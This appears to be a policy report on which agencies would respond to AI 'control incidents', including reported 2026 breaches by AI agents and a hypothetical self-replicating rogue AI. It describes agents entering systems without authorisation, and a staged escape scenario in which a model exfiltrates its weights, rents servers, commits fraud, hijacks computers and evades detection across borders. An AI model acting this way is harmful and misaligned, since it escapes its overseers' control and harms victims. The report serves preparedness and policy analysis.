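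The agencies define a control incident as one in which an AI system is the source. This differs from a cybersecurity incident, already defined in American law, in which a computer system or its information is the target. The Hugging Face break-in was both. The visa applications and the false tip look like control incidents only, because they went through public web forms without any hacking. The agencies' other examples include unauthorised payments and an agent moving physical machinery.

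The distinction fills a gap in PPD-41, the 2016 directive on cyber incidents. The directive divides up the response to attacks on computers, so it does not cover an AI agent that wastes a detective's time without attacking a computer.

The definition leaves out anything an adversary caused. Someone might hide commands in a web page that an agent then reads and obeys (prompt injection), or tamper with the model beforehand so that it misbehaves on cue. The agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed because a person directed them. This is somewhat reasonable, since the FBI can investigate that person under ordinary hacking law. But an engineer who finds an agent inside a stranger's database cannot tell at first whether it got there by itself or followed a malicious instruction. Finnish officials had the same problem with anchors, and they treated the ship as a crime scene before they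 knew the cause. Operators would likewise do well to report an incident before they classify it.

### Who hears about it

National Law Review sets out whom operators should notify:

- the organisations whose systems the agent compromised, including any it only passed through on the way to somewhere else;
- CISA and law enforcement, where a law requires it;
- CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, voluntarily;
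- the public, where appropriate.

In the voluntary reports, operators should focus on what the agent did without permission, why it did so, and which systems it entered. This information would help other companies prevent similar incidents. Victims' reports to the police would seldom include it, because victims usually do not have it.

The Super Intelligence Force is not on this list, although it had demanded immediate disclosure a week earlier. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's records during a test, a careful operator would tell the hospital, CISA, CAISSI, the NSA and the Force, probably the FBI, and perhaps a state office. Several of these could reasonably assume that another was handling the case. Michael's committee may settle on a single reporting channel, which would be one of the more useful things the Force could do before February.

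Much of the rest of the guidance is about detecting problems sooner. The agencies tell operators to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", to place decoys that reveal when an agent leaves its permitted area, and to keep logs that the agent cannot alter. They also want people to verify the key facts of an incident, with cross-checks by models from a different family. Such cross-checks would have made the result of Anthropic's search of its old tests more convincing, because the search relied partly on Claude to review Claude's own transcripts.

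The guidance is voluntary, but National Law Review expects the recommended practices to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct and to appear in contracts, insurers' questionnaires and lawsuits. A victim suing for negligence could point to a published standard the company had ignored. The prospect of such lawsuits may also make companies less candid. Under the guidance, operators should share timelines and transcripts, while National Law Review advises running investigations under a lawyer's direction, where appropriate, to preserve legal protections.

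### The complaint on behalf of victims

The Mitiga executive who wrote about the breaches in TechRadar objects that the guidance addresses the companies running the agents but not the organisations the agents break into. The executive would also include agents hijacked by an adversary, which do just as much damage to a victim. The executive further objects that the agencies' monitoring list covers the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network, but omits the accounts and access tokens an agent uses to act on somebody else's service. Their use leaves records on the victim's side that the agent did not write. The executive wants victims to keep these records and to check an agent's own version of events before accepting it.

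The complaint is slightly overstated, since operators who follow the guidance will notify victims, give them transcripts and set up a channel for outsiders to report problems. But the guidance has no advice for an organisation that finds an intruder and does not know whose agent it is. Hugging Face was in that position for several days in July.

NIST may fill part of this gap. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes NIST's plans to revise its general incident-response guide, which any organisation can use. One part would cover cyberattacks involving AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended harm. NIST also intends to study what AI incident reports should contain. This would all be guidance, so it would not oblige anyone to report incidents either.

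The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 makes such reports less risky for companies by shielding them from some lawsuits when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or one another. Congress let the law lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025 and has since renewed it only for short periods, the latest of which runs into December 2026. The law also fits control incidents imperfectly. Congress wrote it with companies describing attacks in mind, so a company explaining why its own test went wrong may get less protection.

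### CISA outside the room

CISA co-wrote the October guidance but is not a member of the Force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports experts' warnings that, without CISA, the Force could struggle to work with the companies that run critical infrastructure. CISA coordinates security advice across all 16 infrastructure sectors, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* The Force put Kupor, whose office deals with hiring and pensions, in charge of its infrastructure committee.

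CISA may have been too weak to claim a role. Horizon noted that by June 2026 the agency had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. *U.S. cyber leadership vacuum meets the AI era* (Sabin, 2026) reports that it is recruiting again, with roughly 400 candidates in hiring or clearance and at least 600 more hires planned. Senators of both parties oppose Mike LoSapio, the Palantir executive whom Trump nominated to run it.

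The other civilian cyber office has no permanent head. Sean Cairncross left as national cyber director in November, a month after he and Clayton took charge of a working group on carrying out the White House accord. Clayton is now also acting cyber director. A senior official told Sabin that Clayton intends to stay in that role only until the Senate confirms Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer.

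For the moment, Clayton runs the intelligence community, the AI task force and the president's cyber office. This makes it fairly clear who should be asking questions, which might have helped when the CIA lost Mihdhar in Bangkok. But Clayton's authority comes mainly from his access to the president. His intelligence office cannot arrest anyone or search a company's servers, and he has three jobs to do. It is also unusual for the head of American intelligence to oversee American companies at home, because Congress worked hard to keep intelligence agencies out of domestic policing. So far he has only asked companies for information and left enforcement to others, which reduces that concern.

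### Rivals for the testing job

The agencies were competing over AI well before the Force existed. On 5 May, CAISI announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let it test their models before release. A few days later it deleted the announcement at the White House's request, according to Gold's sources. The White House also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and not to attend meetings with other agencies.

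Some officials wanted to send the testing to the NSA. Others replied that only CAISI had the right staff, and that the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate dealings with companies. OpenAI publicly argued for a civilian agency. The June 2026 executive order nevertheless let the NSA's director decide which models the government's voluntary pre-release review covers, and gave NIST only a consulting role.

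In testing, this is a contested threat in the sense used for the boat strikes, though with less at stake so far. The contest has had practical effects. When Gold wrote, CAISI had about 30 staff, less than $15 million a year and no permanent director, and its inability to attend meetings left it badly placed to warn anyone. The October guidance is a sign of improvement, since CAISI and the NSA wrote it together and both will receive reports, but it did not settle which of them should follow up on an alarming report.

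A White House official told CNN that the president's team was "working closely together". Others in the administration defend the spread of responsibility, arguing that AI touches many industries and that a fixed system might soon be out of date. Clayton says that the developer is responsible for what its product does, and that the FTC or the Justice Department will enforce the law.

This position is coherent and resembles how governments treat most dangerous products. It also spares the agencies from deciding in advance which of them is responsible for an escaped AI agent. Its weakness is that both enforcers act after the harm and only if someone broke a law, and it is doubtful that the known breaches violated hacking or consumer law.

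### A power to order a shutdown

On 23 July, a day after Sam Altman acknowledged the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model that the company had lost control of. The bill also provides for incident reporting and the preservation of forensic records, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

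The power to order a shutdown would have changed little in the known breaches, because the operators stopped their agents once they understood what was happening. It could matter if a company refused to stop, or kept a profitable system running while it disputed the evidence. DW points out that the government would still depend on the company to carry out the order, which assumes that the company can. The reporting clause has received less attention but would have helped more in those breaches.

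### California, New York and Britain

Two American states have gone further than the federal government by penalizing developers who fail to report incidents. Under California's law, in force since January 2026, developers of the most advanced models must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

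New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours to report an incident. Reports will go to a new office in the state's financial regulator, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The shorter deadline may matter less than it seems. California's definition requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe, unless a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York's legislators brought their final version close to California's, so it will probably not cover many more incidents. The federal guidance covers far more kinds of event than either law, including near-misses, but carries no fine. An operator whose agent reads someone else's customer database could face a state penalty for hiding it only if something much worse followed.

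The states' duties may not last either, because the administration asked Congress in March 2026 to override state AI laws. Congress had not done so when SecureWorld published *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*.

Britain divides the work by function. The AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, tests advanced models by agreement with the companies and has about three times CAISI's staff. The National Cyber Security Centre helps victims of serious attacks. It is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, so it can draw on foreign intelligence more directly than CISA can. The National Crime Agency and the police investigate and make arrests.

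This works well enough for an ordinary hacker. But the police have much the same difficulty as the FBI with an agent that nobody instructed, because Britain's 1990 hacking law requires the offender to know that the access is unauthorised. The institute understands the models best but cannot compel a company to talk to it. If personal data leaks, the company usually has 72 hours to tell the data protection regulator, whether a human or an agent caused the leak. This duty may be the most useful British rule for these cases, though it would not have covered the false murder tip.

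### Duties, powers and gaps

| Body | Duty in an AI incident | Power | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinate agencies and design a reporting system | Pressure through its members; no legal power cited | May end in February 2027; CISA has no seat |
| FBI and Justice Department | Investigate and prosecute crimes | Warrants, arrests, charges | Hacking law generally needs a person with intent |
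| FTC | Protect consumers | Investigate and sue companies | Victims may not be the company's consumers |
| CISA | Help victims and secure civilian agencies | Binding orders to most civilian agencies | Cannot order an AI company to act; no confirmed director |
| CAISSI | Test models and receive voluntary reports | None over companies | Few staff; no duty on companies to report |
| NSA | Receive voluntary reports and choose models for review | Intelligence abroad; monitoring of military networks | Generally cannot monitor private American servers |
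| Homeland Security, if the shutdown bill passes | Respond when a company loses control of a model | Order the company to shut it down | Needs early notice and a company able to obey |
| California | Receive reports of critical safety incidents | Fines up to $1 million | Mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes |
| New York, from January 2027 | Receive reports within 72 hours | Fines up to $3 million for repeat violations | Probably as narrow as California's law |
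| UK AI Security Institute | Test advanced models | None over companies | Depends on their cooperation |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre | Help victims of serious attacks | Advice and intelligence | Cannot make arrests or stop a company's tests |
| UK police and National Crime Agency | Investigate crimes | Searches and arrests | Hacking law needs a person who knew |

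## Which agencies would act against a self-sustaining rogue AI

No American agency appears to have a published duty to stop an AI system that keeps itself running outside anyone's control. If such a system escaped, which agency took charge would depend on where its copies were running and what they had done, and both could change within days.

In a hypothetical case, an American company is testing a new model when one of its agents copies out the model's weights, the large file of numbers a computer needs to run it. The copies then rent servers, earn and steal money, take over other people's computers, spread abroad and finally disrupt hospitals and the power grid. Nobody has told them to do any of this. A real case could skip some of these stages or pass through several at once.

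### How well AI systems can copy themselves

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on simplified versions of the tasks involved in copying themselves. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that their success rate rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, but found no evidence that models were trying to copy themselves spontaneously. AISI also thought the models would probably fail in real conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computers, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

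Newer models are much better at gaining access. On 1 December 2026 the institute announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken control of a simulated company's research systems in every run they completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. However, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The test ended once the models broke in, so it did not show whether they could have stayed there.

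Much smaller models could also be only months away from copying themselves between cheap household devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes, according to Zhou and Freeman's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Anthropic, 2026). These models can already complete many of the steps but make mistakes when they combine them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process, although the researchers had removed some security steps (Reuters, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns*, 2026). If small models keep improving at their past rate, they would reach the same level by the end of 2026.

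Nobody appears to have reported an AI system sustaining itself outside a test. But the skills this requires have improved quickly enough that governments should know which agencies would respond.

### Who the offender would be

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes "whoever" intentionally gains access to a computer without authorisation. Its definition of a person ends with the words "legal or other entity", and a prosecutor could argue that this covers a computer program. A judge would probably reject that argument, because the others on the list (individuals, companies, universities, banks and government bodies) can all answer a charge in court. No court seems to have ruled on the question, and this reading is the report's own. Even if a court did convict an AI, the conviction would not stop its copies from running.

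Lawyers therefore look to the company rather than the model, as former FTC official Aaron Rieke told a panel described in *Panel* (Keith, 2026). But prosecutors would have the same difficulty proving intent as in the 2026 breaches. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Justice Department policy requires proof that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. That knowledge would be even harder to prove if the copy had left the company's systems months earlier, because the company would not know which computers it was entering.

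Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that the reports on Hugging Face would read like a confession if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". But that change adds what prosecutors lack, a person who can intend a crime and whose employer a court can often hold responsible.

Some people doubt that an AI can operate without a human behind it. Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, argues in Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* that an agent's autonomy always begins with something a human gave it, such as a task, a password or a tool. This describes the agents in the 2026 tests well, but it would fit less well for a copy that had spent six months paying for its own servers.

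The question of intent could also affect attempts to delete the copies. The FBI does not have to name a culprit to get a warrant, but it must point to a crime. The federal rule that lets one judge issue a warrant for hacked computers in five or more districts applies to "an investigation of a violation" of the hacking law's provisions on damage. In the first days a warrant would probably be easy to get, because investigators could not rule out a human hacker. If they later did rule one out, then on a strict reading, which is again this report's own, the FBI's grounds for a warrant would have weakened because it understood the case better. Most judges would try to avoid such an absurd result, but lawyers might have to argue about it while the copies spread.

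### Whether it would count as foreign

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 defines foreign powers as foreign governments and bodies they control, factions of foreign nations, foreign political organisations, and groups engaged in international terrorism or the spread of weapons of mass destruction. An AI that escaped from an American laboratory and takes orders from nobody fits none of these categories. Nor is it an agent of a foreign power, since an agent generally has to act for one. The FBI would therefore struggle to get an intelligence warrant unless it had reason to think that a foreign government was using the AI.

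This might not change if the AI moved to a server abroad. The National Security Act of 1947 defines foreign intelligence as information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign governments, organisations or persons, or about international terrorism. A program running on a server in Frankfurt is not obviously a foreign person, and its weights would still belong to an American company.

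Government lawyers could reply that the surveillance law's definition of a person includes any "entity", and that a copy running abroad is a foreign entity. No published ruling seems to settle the point, so both arguments are only interpretations of the text. The government's would be a smaller stretch than treating the crews of drug boats as enemy fighters. The NSA could also collect information about foreign criminals or officials who were dealing with the copies, without having to decide the copies' legal status.

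### On the operator's own computers

The company would probably notice first, because only its staff can see the test, though they might miss a good deal. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that AI agents there plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents did not have the means to make these deployments highly robust, but METR expected them to get substantially better at it within months. The report may be incomplete, because the companies could redact what they had told METR and any of them could have dropped out without the public hearing about it.

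At this stage the company has nearly all the power it needs, since it can cut the network connection, cancel passwords and switch off the machines. Federal guidance from October 2026 flags two channels as particular concerns: copying weights and running a model where nobody monitors it, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. But the company has no general federal duty to report an escape, and admitting one could alarm its customers and invite lawsuits. The government cannot order a shutdown unless Congress passes the pending bill.

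The company should call for help as soon as it suspects that the weights have left its network. In practice it might wait, because its records could show a large transfer of data without showing what was in it, and the staff would want to be sure before telling the FBI they had lost a model.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so there might be no AI company running it. A hobbyist could start the first copy on a home computer and lose track of it. Most of the known victims in 2026 learned what had happened because an AI company searched its own records, and in this case no company would have records to search.

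### On rented servers, with no victim

One copy now runs on servers in Virginia that it rents from a cloud company. It pays on time and has harmed nobody. It looks to the cloud company like a customer who uses a lot of computing power, as most AI customers do.

The cloud company is the only organisation well placed to notice anything, though it may need the operator to warn it what to look for. It does not need a warrant to suspend a customer who has broken its terms, for example by giving a false name. But it has no duty to look for rogue AI and good commercial reasons not to inspect its customers' data. Identity checks on new customers might not help much. Kurir's *Zašto su AI agenti opasniji od običnih četbotova* describes an AISI experiment in July 2026 in which an agent invented several online identities to try to get malicious code accepted into a public software project.

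The FBI would have little to investigate. The company has lost its weights, but a theft case normally requires a person who stole them, and the customer in Virginia has not broken into anything. The NSA generally cannot monitor American servers, and CISA and CAISSI can only advise the cloud company. This is an unassigned threat because no agency has both the duty and the power to act.

This gap exists for a good reason, since few people would want the police to search the servers of paying customers on the suspicion that one of them was not human. Still, closing one account is much easier than anything the authorities would have to do later. The operator could end this stage by telling the cloud company which model it had lost and how to recognise it. Otherwise, an agency would probably first get involved when the copy committed a recognisable crime.

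### Earning and stealing money

The copies would need money for servers. They might earn it honestly at first, perhaps by writing software for clients who never meet their contractors. The clients would get their software and have no reason to complain. Earning money may be hard, though, since the Claude model that tried to get money for a phone number in 2026 failed each time.

If copies of the AI turned to fraud, banks and payment companies would probably notice before any agency did. Banks have to report suspicious transactions to the Treasury. The FBI and the Secret Service both investigate financial crime and can ask courts to freeze accounts. The government can also bring a case against the money itself instead of its owner, which would help if the owner were not a person. It would still have to connect the money to a crime, and fraud, like hacking, normally requires somebody to intend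 it.

A more practical difficulty is that the thefts might look unrelated. If 200 people each lost $400, they would complain to different banks and police forces, and each complaint would seem too small to justify much work. No agency would see the whole pattern until somebody put the complaints together. Aum's neighbours similarly complained about strange smells to police forces that had not shared information.

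The FBI would probably take over once an investigator saw that all the stolen money was paying for servers. It would sensibly assume that a human gang was responsible and look for one, and it could take weeks to discover that no gang existed.

### On hijacked computers in the United States

Once the copies move into other people's computers, there are victims, and the FBI clearly has the duty to investigate. The owners or a private security company would probably notice first, as FireEye did with SolarWinds. CISA would help the victims and warn others.

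The government's powers are strongest here. The FBI can examine a computer without a warrant if the owner consents, and courts have repeatedly allowed the bureau to remove malicious software from machines whose owners did not know about it. But those operations dealt with programs whose behaviour investigators could study and predict. Zhou and Freeman warn that an AI could work out how to use unfamiliar devices on its own. In their tests, a small model got AI software running on eight of nine types of hardware. By the time the FBI had tested a removal command, the copies might have changed. The bureau also could not use arrests, which can shut down a criminal gang even when some of its software survives.

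Investigators might find it hard to tell a rogue AI from one that a hacker is using, because both could leave much the same traces on a victim's computer. According to Kurir, the security company CloudSek found that hackers linked to Kazakhstan had used an autonomous AI system to steal more than 2,000 documents from Tajikistan's government.

This uncertainty would do less harm than it did in the Gulf of Finland, because the FBI leads in both cases and can start before it knows the answer. It would still need help from the original company, which knows best how its model behaves, but it can only get that help if somebody recognises the model. A security researcher who finds an unfamiliar AI on a dentist's computer has no obvious way to find out whose it is.

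### On servers abroad

Some copies now run in Germany and others in a country that does not cooperate with American police. The NSA could notice them first if they communicated over networks it was already watching, but a foreign cloud company or cyber centre might just as easily be first.

In Germany, the local police would be mainly responsible. The FBI could ask them to seize a server. Friendly police forces can act quickly in an emergency, although formal requests for evidence often take months. In the uncooperative country, the FBI would have almost no power. American intelligence officers or soldiers might be able to reach the server, but their legal authority is less clear than it would be against another state.

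A federal law allows the armed forces, when properly authorised, to defend the country in cyberspace, "including in response to malicious cyber activity" by a foreign power. Because of the word "including", the law could also cover other adversaries. A separate provision, passed in 2018, lets the president authorise operations to disrupt campaigns of cyberattacks, but only those by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. On this report's reading, the president could probably send Cyber Command after the AI's copies, but his lawyers would have to decide which authority he was using. They would also have to consider whether the country that owned the server would regard the operation as an attack.

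A copy of the AI could move from Virginia to Frankfurt and back in a day. The NSA would have to hand the case to the FBI each time the copy returned to the United States, and the FBI would need new legal authority each time it reached another American server. The NSA might also prefer to watch one copy in the hope of finding the others, while the police might want to delete it at once.

A foreign government that found the rogue AI on a local server might keep it rather than delete it, because the weights of an advanced American model are valuable. The case would then include a more familiar kind of espionage, with human suspects, and the NSA and the FBI's counterintelligence agents would know how to handle that part.

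### When essential services are at risk

Copies of the AI begin to disrupt hospital records and a power grid's controls, perhaps only because they are taking over computers to run on. Hospital staff and grid engineers would notice first, although they might mistake this for ransomware or an ordinary fault. CISA would help them, the FBI would investigate, and the departments responsible for health and energy would also respond.

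The president has much wider powers in an emergency. If he declares a grid security emergency, the energy secretary can order power companies to take protective measures. The legal definition includes "a malicious act using electronic communication". An older law lets the president close communications networks during "a state or threat of war". Lawyers could dispute whether a program with no human behind it can be malicious or threaten war, but few judges would want to consider that question during a blackout, so legal doubts would probably matter least at this stage.

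Practical preparation would matter more. According to Kurir, the American task force on AI was still discussing in November 2026 how banks, energy companies and emergency services should report attacks involving AI. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that CISA has since issued guidance on defensive measures. Private companies own most of the equipment, and somebody would have to decide what to disconnect and how long a hospital could manage without it.

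The blackout would bring in every agency with a claim to jurisdiction, so no formal hand-off would be needed by then, but the agencies' aims could conflict. Engineers would want to restore power, the FBI would want to preserve evidence, and military commanders might want to disable servers that the NSA was still watching.

### What 84 days would allow

Australia's government learned of the intrusion into its Medicare portal 84 days after it happened. The agent responsible made no known copies of itself, but a self-sustaining AI could use such a delay to grow.

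If the number of copies doubled every 30 days, one copy would become about 7 in 84 days. Doubling every 14 days would produce 64, and doubling every 7 days would produce 4,096. These doubling times are assumptions, since nobody has measured one outside a test. Zhou and Freeman expect that copies of a small model spreading between household devices might take days to double in number, which they consider slow for malicious software.

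Earlier notice would help most if the AI copied itself quickly. Authorities who heard after 42 days instead of 84 would face 64 copies instead of 4,096 if the number doubled every week, but about 3 instead of 7 if it doubled every month.

The copies would not keep multiplying at a constant rate, because they would run out of money or of computers they could break into, and somebody would become suspicious. A large model needs expensive servers, and renting enough for 4,096 copies without attracting attention would be very difficult. Small models could spread more quietly, though each copy would be less capable.

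### Plans for losing control

RAND, an American research institute, examined how well governments and companies had prepared for such an emergency. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no common way of analysing the risk, no agreement on the best warning signs and no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They wrote that firewalls and malware detection might not be enough, and that containment might fail if an AI gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. They recommended a shared definition of loss of control, regular exercises and better tracking of computing resources, and suggested that governments consider mandatory reporting.

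The American definition of a control incident now meets part of the first recommendation. A threshold for government action would be more useful, because officials would know when a company's problem had become theirs. In the hypothetical case, the threshold could be when the weights leave the company, when the copy first steals money or when it hijacks its first computer. The company, the FBI and the White House might each choose a different one.

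*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts catastrophic incidents by the kind of response they need. It first separates those in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Governments cannot plan a response to the impossible cases, so they should make infrastructure harder to take over and prevent such cases.

He then divides the costly cases into accidental and adversarial ones. People can lose control by accident when many AI systems interact too fast for anyone to intervene, or when people become too dependent on them. He recommends automatic circuit-breakers for these cases, like the rules that halt share trading in a crash. In an adversarial case, an AI works against the people trying to control it, so the authorities should escalate in steps and keep each measure in place until they have confirmed that the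 threat is gone. The invented case began with a mistake in a test, but it would be adversarial if it became large enough to count as catastrophic.

Gruetzemacher also proposes three classes of response:

- Class 0 affects at most a single data centre, and the developer can often manage it alone.
- Class 1 restricts important infrastructure, for example by shutting down groups of servers or parts of the network.
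- Class 2 shuts down essential infrastructure on a wide scale, including electricity, and could harm billions of people through lost food, water and medical supplies.

Operators can already carry out most Class 0 measures, and only a head of government could plausibly order Class 2. The main gap in American authority is between these two classes. Outside a declared emergency, no agency seems to have a general power to switch off private cloud servers across several states because a rogue AI is using them.

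Class 1 measures also assume that the AI depends on equipment the authorities can control. Gruetzemacher describes a short window after an escape when this is likely, because the AI has not yet spread and still needs particular computers. A harder case is what he calls an "ARA swarm" (autonomous replication and adaptation), which consists of many unsophisticated copies spread across cloud servers and household devices. Together the copies are difficult to eradicate, and closing data centres would leave those on household devices running.

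His framework leaves out detection, which accounted for most of the delay in the 2026 breaches. It would therefore help an official who already knew about a rogue AI more than one who had noticed only unusual payments and a slow server.

### How far existing powers would go

A rogue AI might never reach the later stages. An advanced model needs specialised chips, and a cloud company renting them out can suspend a customer quickly. The operator might also stop the agent before the weights left the operator's systems. An escaped copy would have to keep finding money and new computers while engineers who knew the model well were looking for it, which would leave it less computing power for anything else.

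Police may also be able to use existing cybercrime powers against a rogue AI, even though criminal intent is hard to attribute to one. Any AI that grew large would probably have to break into systems or deceive people. Detectives usually start without knowing who committed a crime, so they could investigate these acts as ordinary crimes until they learned that an AI was responsible. People who knowingly helped a copy of the AI could also face charges. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, notes that an executive order already directs prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to gain illegal access to computers.

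These arguments depend on early discovery. They are strongest for a large model on American cloud servers, if the operator notices the escape and warns the cloud companies. They are weaker for small models on household devices, whose owners may never check them, and for models on servers in countries that refuse to help.

Agencies' existing powers would probably be enough to deal with a clumsy escape in which a copy of the AI soon broke into a company that was monitoring its network. A quieter copy could last much longer on a rented server, because no agency would have a reason to look for a copy that paid its bills.

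## What the cases share and which remedies worked

In each case below, a threat crossed a boundary between agencies or legal categories. The cases don't include a self-sustaining rogue AI because nobody has reported one outside a test.

| Case | Line crossed | Type of failure | First to notice | What prompted a change | The change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Qaeda before 2001 | Foreign and domestic; intelligence and police | Divided | NSA and CIA | The attacks of 11 September | Patriot Act, homeland security department, counterterrorism centre |
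| Aum in Japan | Prefectures; police and military | Divided | Recruits' parents, in 1989 | The subway attack | Police may act outside their prefecture |
| Aum abroad | Foreign and domestic; states and private groups | Nearly unassigned | An American supplier and Australian customs, in 1993 | The subway attack | A US Senate staff inquiry |
| Drug cartels | Police and military | Mismatched owner on land, contested at sea | Police and military, decades ago | A presidential decision | Terrorist designations, strikes on boats |
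| Drones in Denmark and Germany | Police and military | Divided | Witnesses at airports | Airport closures | German drone centre, bills to widen powers |
| Cables off Finland | Coastal waters and open sea; accident and crime | Mismatched owner | Finnish authorities, within three hours | An appeal | Wider jurisdiction, not yet final |
| Foreign hackers | Foreign and domestic | Divided | FireEye, in the SolarWinds case | The Exchange break-ins of 2021 | FBI removes malware under warrants |
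| AI agent breaches of 2026 | Accident and crime | Partly unassigned | Hugging Face | Companies' disclosures | Task force, voluntary guidance |

The agencies failed at different points. Before September 2001 the FBI did not know what the CIA knew, and no agency had detected the SolarWinds intrusion when FireEye announced it. Japan's National Police Agency had its soil test result four months before the subway attack but hesitated to act on it. Finnish prosecutors and American drug investigators knew whom they wanted but could not reach them. Sharing files would have helped the FBI in 2001 but not the Finnish prosecutors.

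In at least four of the eight cases, people outside the security agencies noticed the threat first. Reforms that only improve communication between agencies would not solve this problem, because an agency cannot share a warning that a parent or a software company tried and failed to give it.

How far a reform goes seems to depend on whether people died. The attacks in New York and Tokyo led to new laws, in Japan within weeks. Where nobody died, governments mostly set up coordinating bodies or published guidance, as the United States has done so far with AI. The cartel case is an exception, since no single event prompted the 2025 change.

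### Legal bars, real and imagined

The law rarely stopped anyone from noticing a threat. No statute kept the CIA from putting Mihdhar on the watchlist, or the Kanagawa police from following up a tip about the Sakamoto family. The NSA's exclusion from American networks is the main exception.

Legal barriers mattered more once someone wanted to act. The law of the sea stopped the first Finnish trial, and Germany's constitution limits what soldiers may do about a drone. A prosecutor who charged an AI company over Hugging Face would probably fail because they would have to prove intent. The Tokyo police had no case in the capital, but this was only partly a barrier because other forces could have searched without them.

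Officials have also obeyed legal limits that did not exist. The wall at the FBI, and perhaps the misreading of the Posse Comitatus Act during the Los Angeles riots, led people to do less than the law allowed, which was usually safer for their careers. In the boat strikes, officials faced the opposite pressure because they had to accept the president's broad view of his powers. Misreadings of the law therefore look more like a result of officials' incentives than a separate cause.

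### What agencies think their job is

The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that agencies care less about growing than about continuing to do what they already do. In a LessWrong review of Wilson's *Bureaucracy*, the policy consultant davekasten collects some of the examples. The FBI did not want money for drug investigations, because agents could not solve the drug trade as they could solve a kidnapping. The Agriculture Department tried to give up the food stamp program, which made up two-thirds of its budget. A Kirkus review of *The Investigators*, another of Wilson's books, adds that J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's long-serving director, also wanted to keep his agents away from temptation.

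This explains several things that a simple theory of turf wars does not. A CIA employee thought watchlisting was "not incumbent" on the bin Laden unit, where nobody regarded it as real work. NSA officials waited for requests because they saw themselves as suppliers. General Nakasone declined when senators offered him more power over domestic networks in 2021.

Writing in Risk & Regulation in 2018, Tobias Bach, Kai Wegrich and Martin Lodge describe four biases that affect whole organisations:

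- Selective perception: a unit concentrates on its own goals and neglects the areas where its work meets another's. The CIA official on loan to the FBI was thinking about South-East Asia when he read that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles.
- Bureaucratic politics: agencies protect their independence and popularity, fight over attractive tasks and avoid unpopular ones.
- Blind spots: members of one profession do not know what they are failing to see. American agencies searching for governments with chemical weapons did not know that they were overlooking a religious group.
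- Achilles' heels: every structure has its own weakness. A strict hierarchy distorts information on its way up, and a flat organisation struggles to decide.

They also say that "underlap", where no organisation wants to take on a problem, is much more common than overlap. They give no count, but the cases above fit the claim, since agencies openly competed only over drug boats and the testing of AI models. Bach and Wegrich, in *Blind Spots, Biased Attention, and the Politics of Non-coordination*, trace such failures to behaviour that is reasonable from inside each organisation. The CIA's practice of handing cases from desk to desk was sensible for most of its work, but it failed with a man who moved between the areas that different desks covered.

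A government agency has less reason than a company to give up such habits. Competitors replace firms that fail to adapt, as the National Academies point out, whereas interest groups and politicians keep agencies running.

Wilson's account is weak because it can explain almost any outcome afterwards: whether an agency takes a job or refuses it, the decision can be attributed to its culture. Wilson doubted that anyone would ever produce a theory of organisations worth the name. Still, his account suggests that the FBI will pursue criminals who use AI agents much more eagerly than it pursues AI agents that escape by accident. Director Patel's answer to Senator Hawley fits this prediction. A vigorous FBI investigation of a breach with no suspected criminal would count against Wilson's account.

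### Waiting for someone else to act

Agencies may also fail to act even when the law permits it and the task suits them. When any one of them could deal with a threat, each may hope that another will take on the burden. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) modelled this kind of situation as a game and linked it to Darley and Latané's research on how responsibility diffuses among bystanders.

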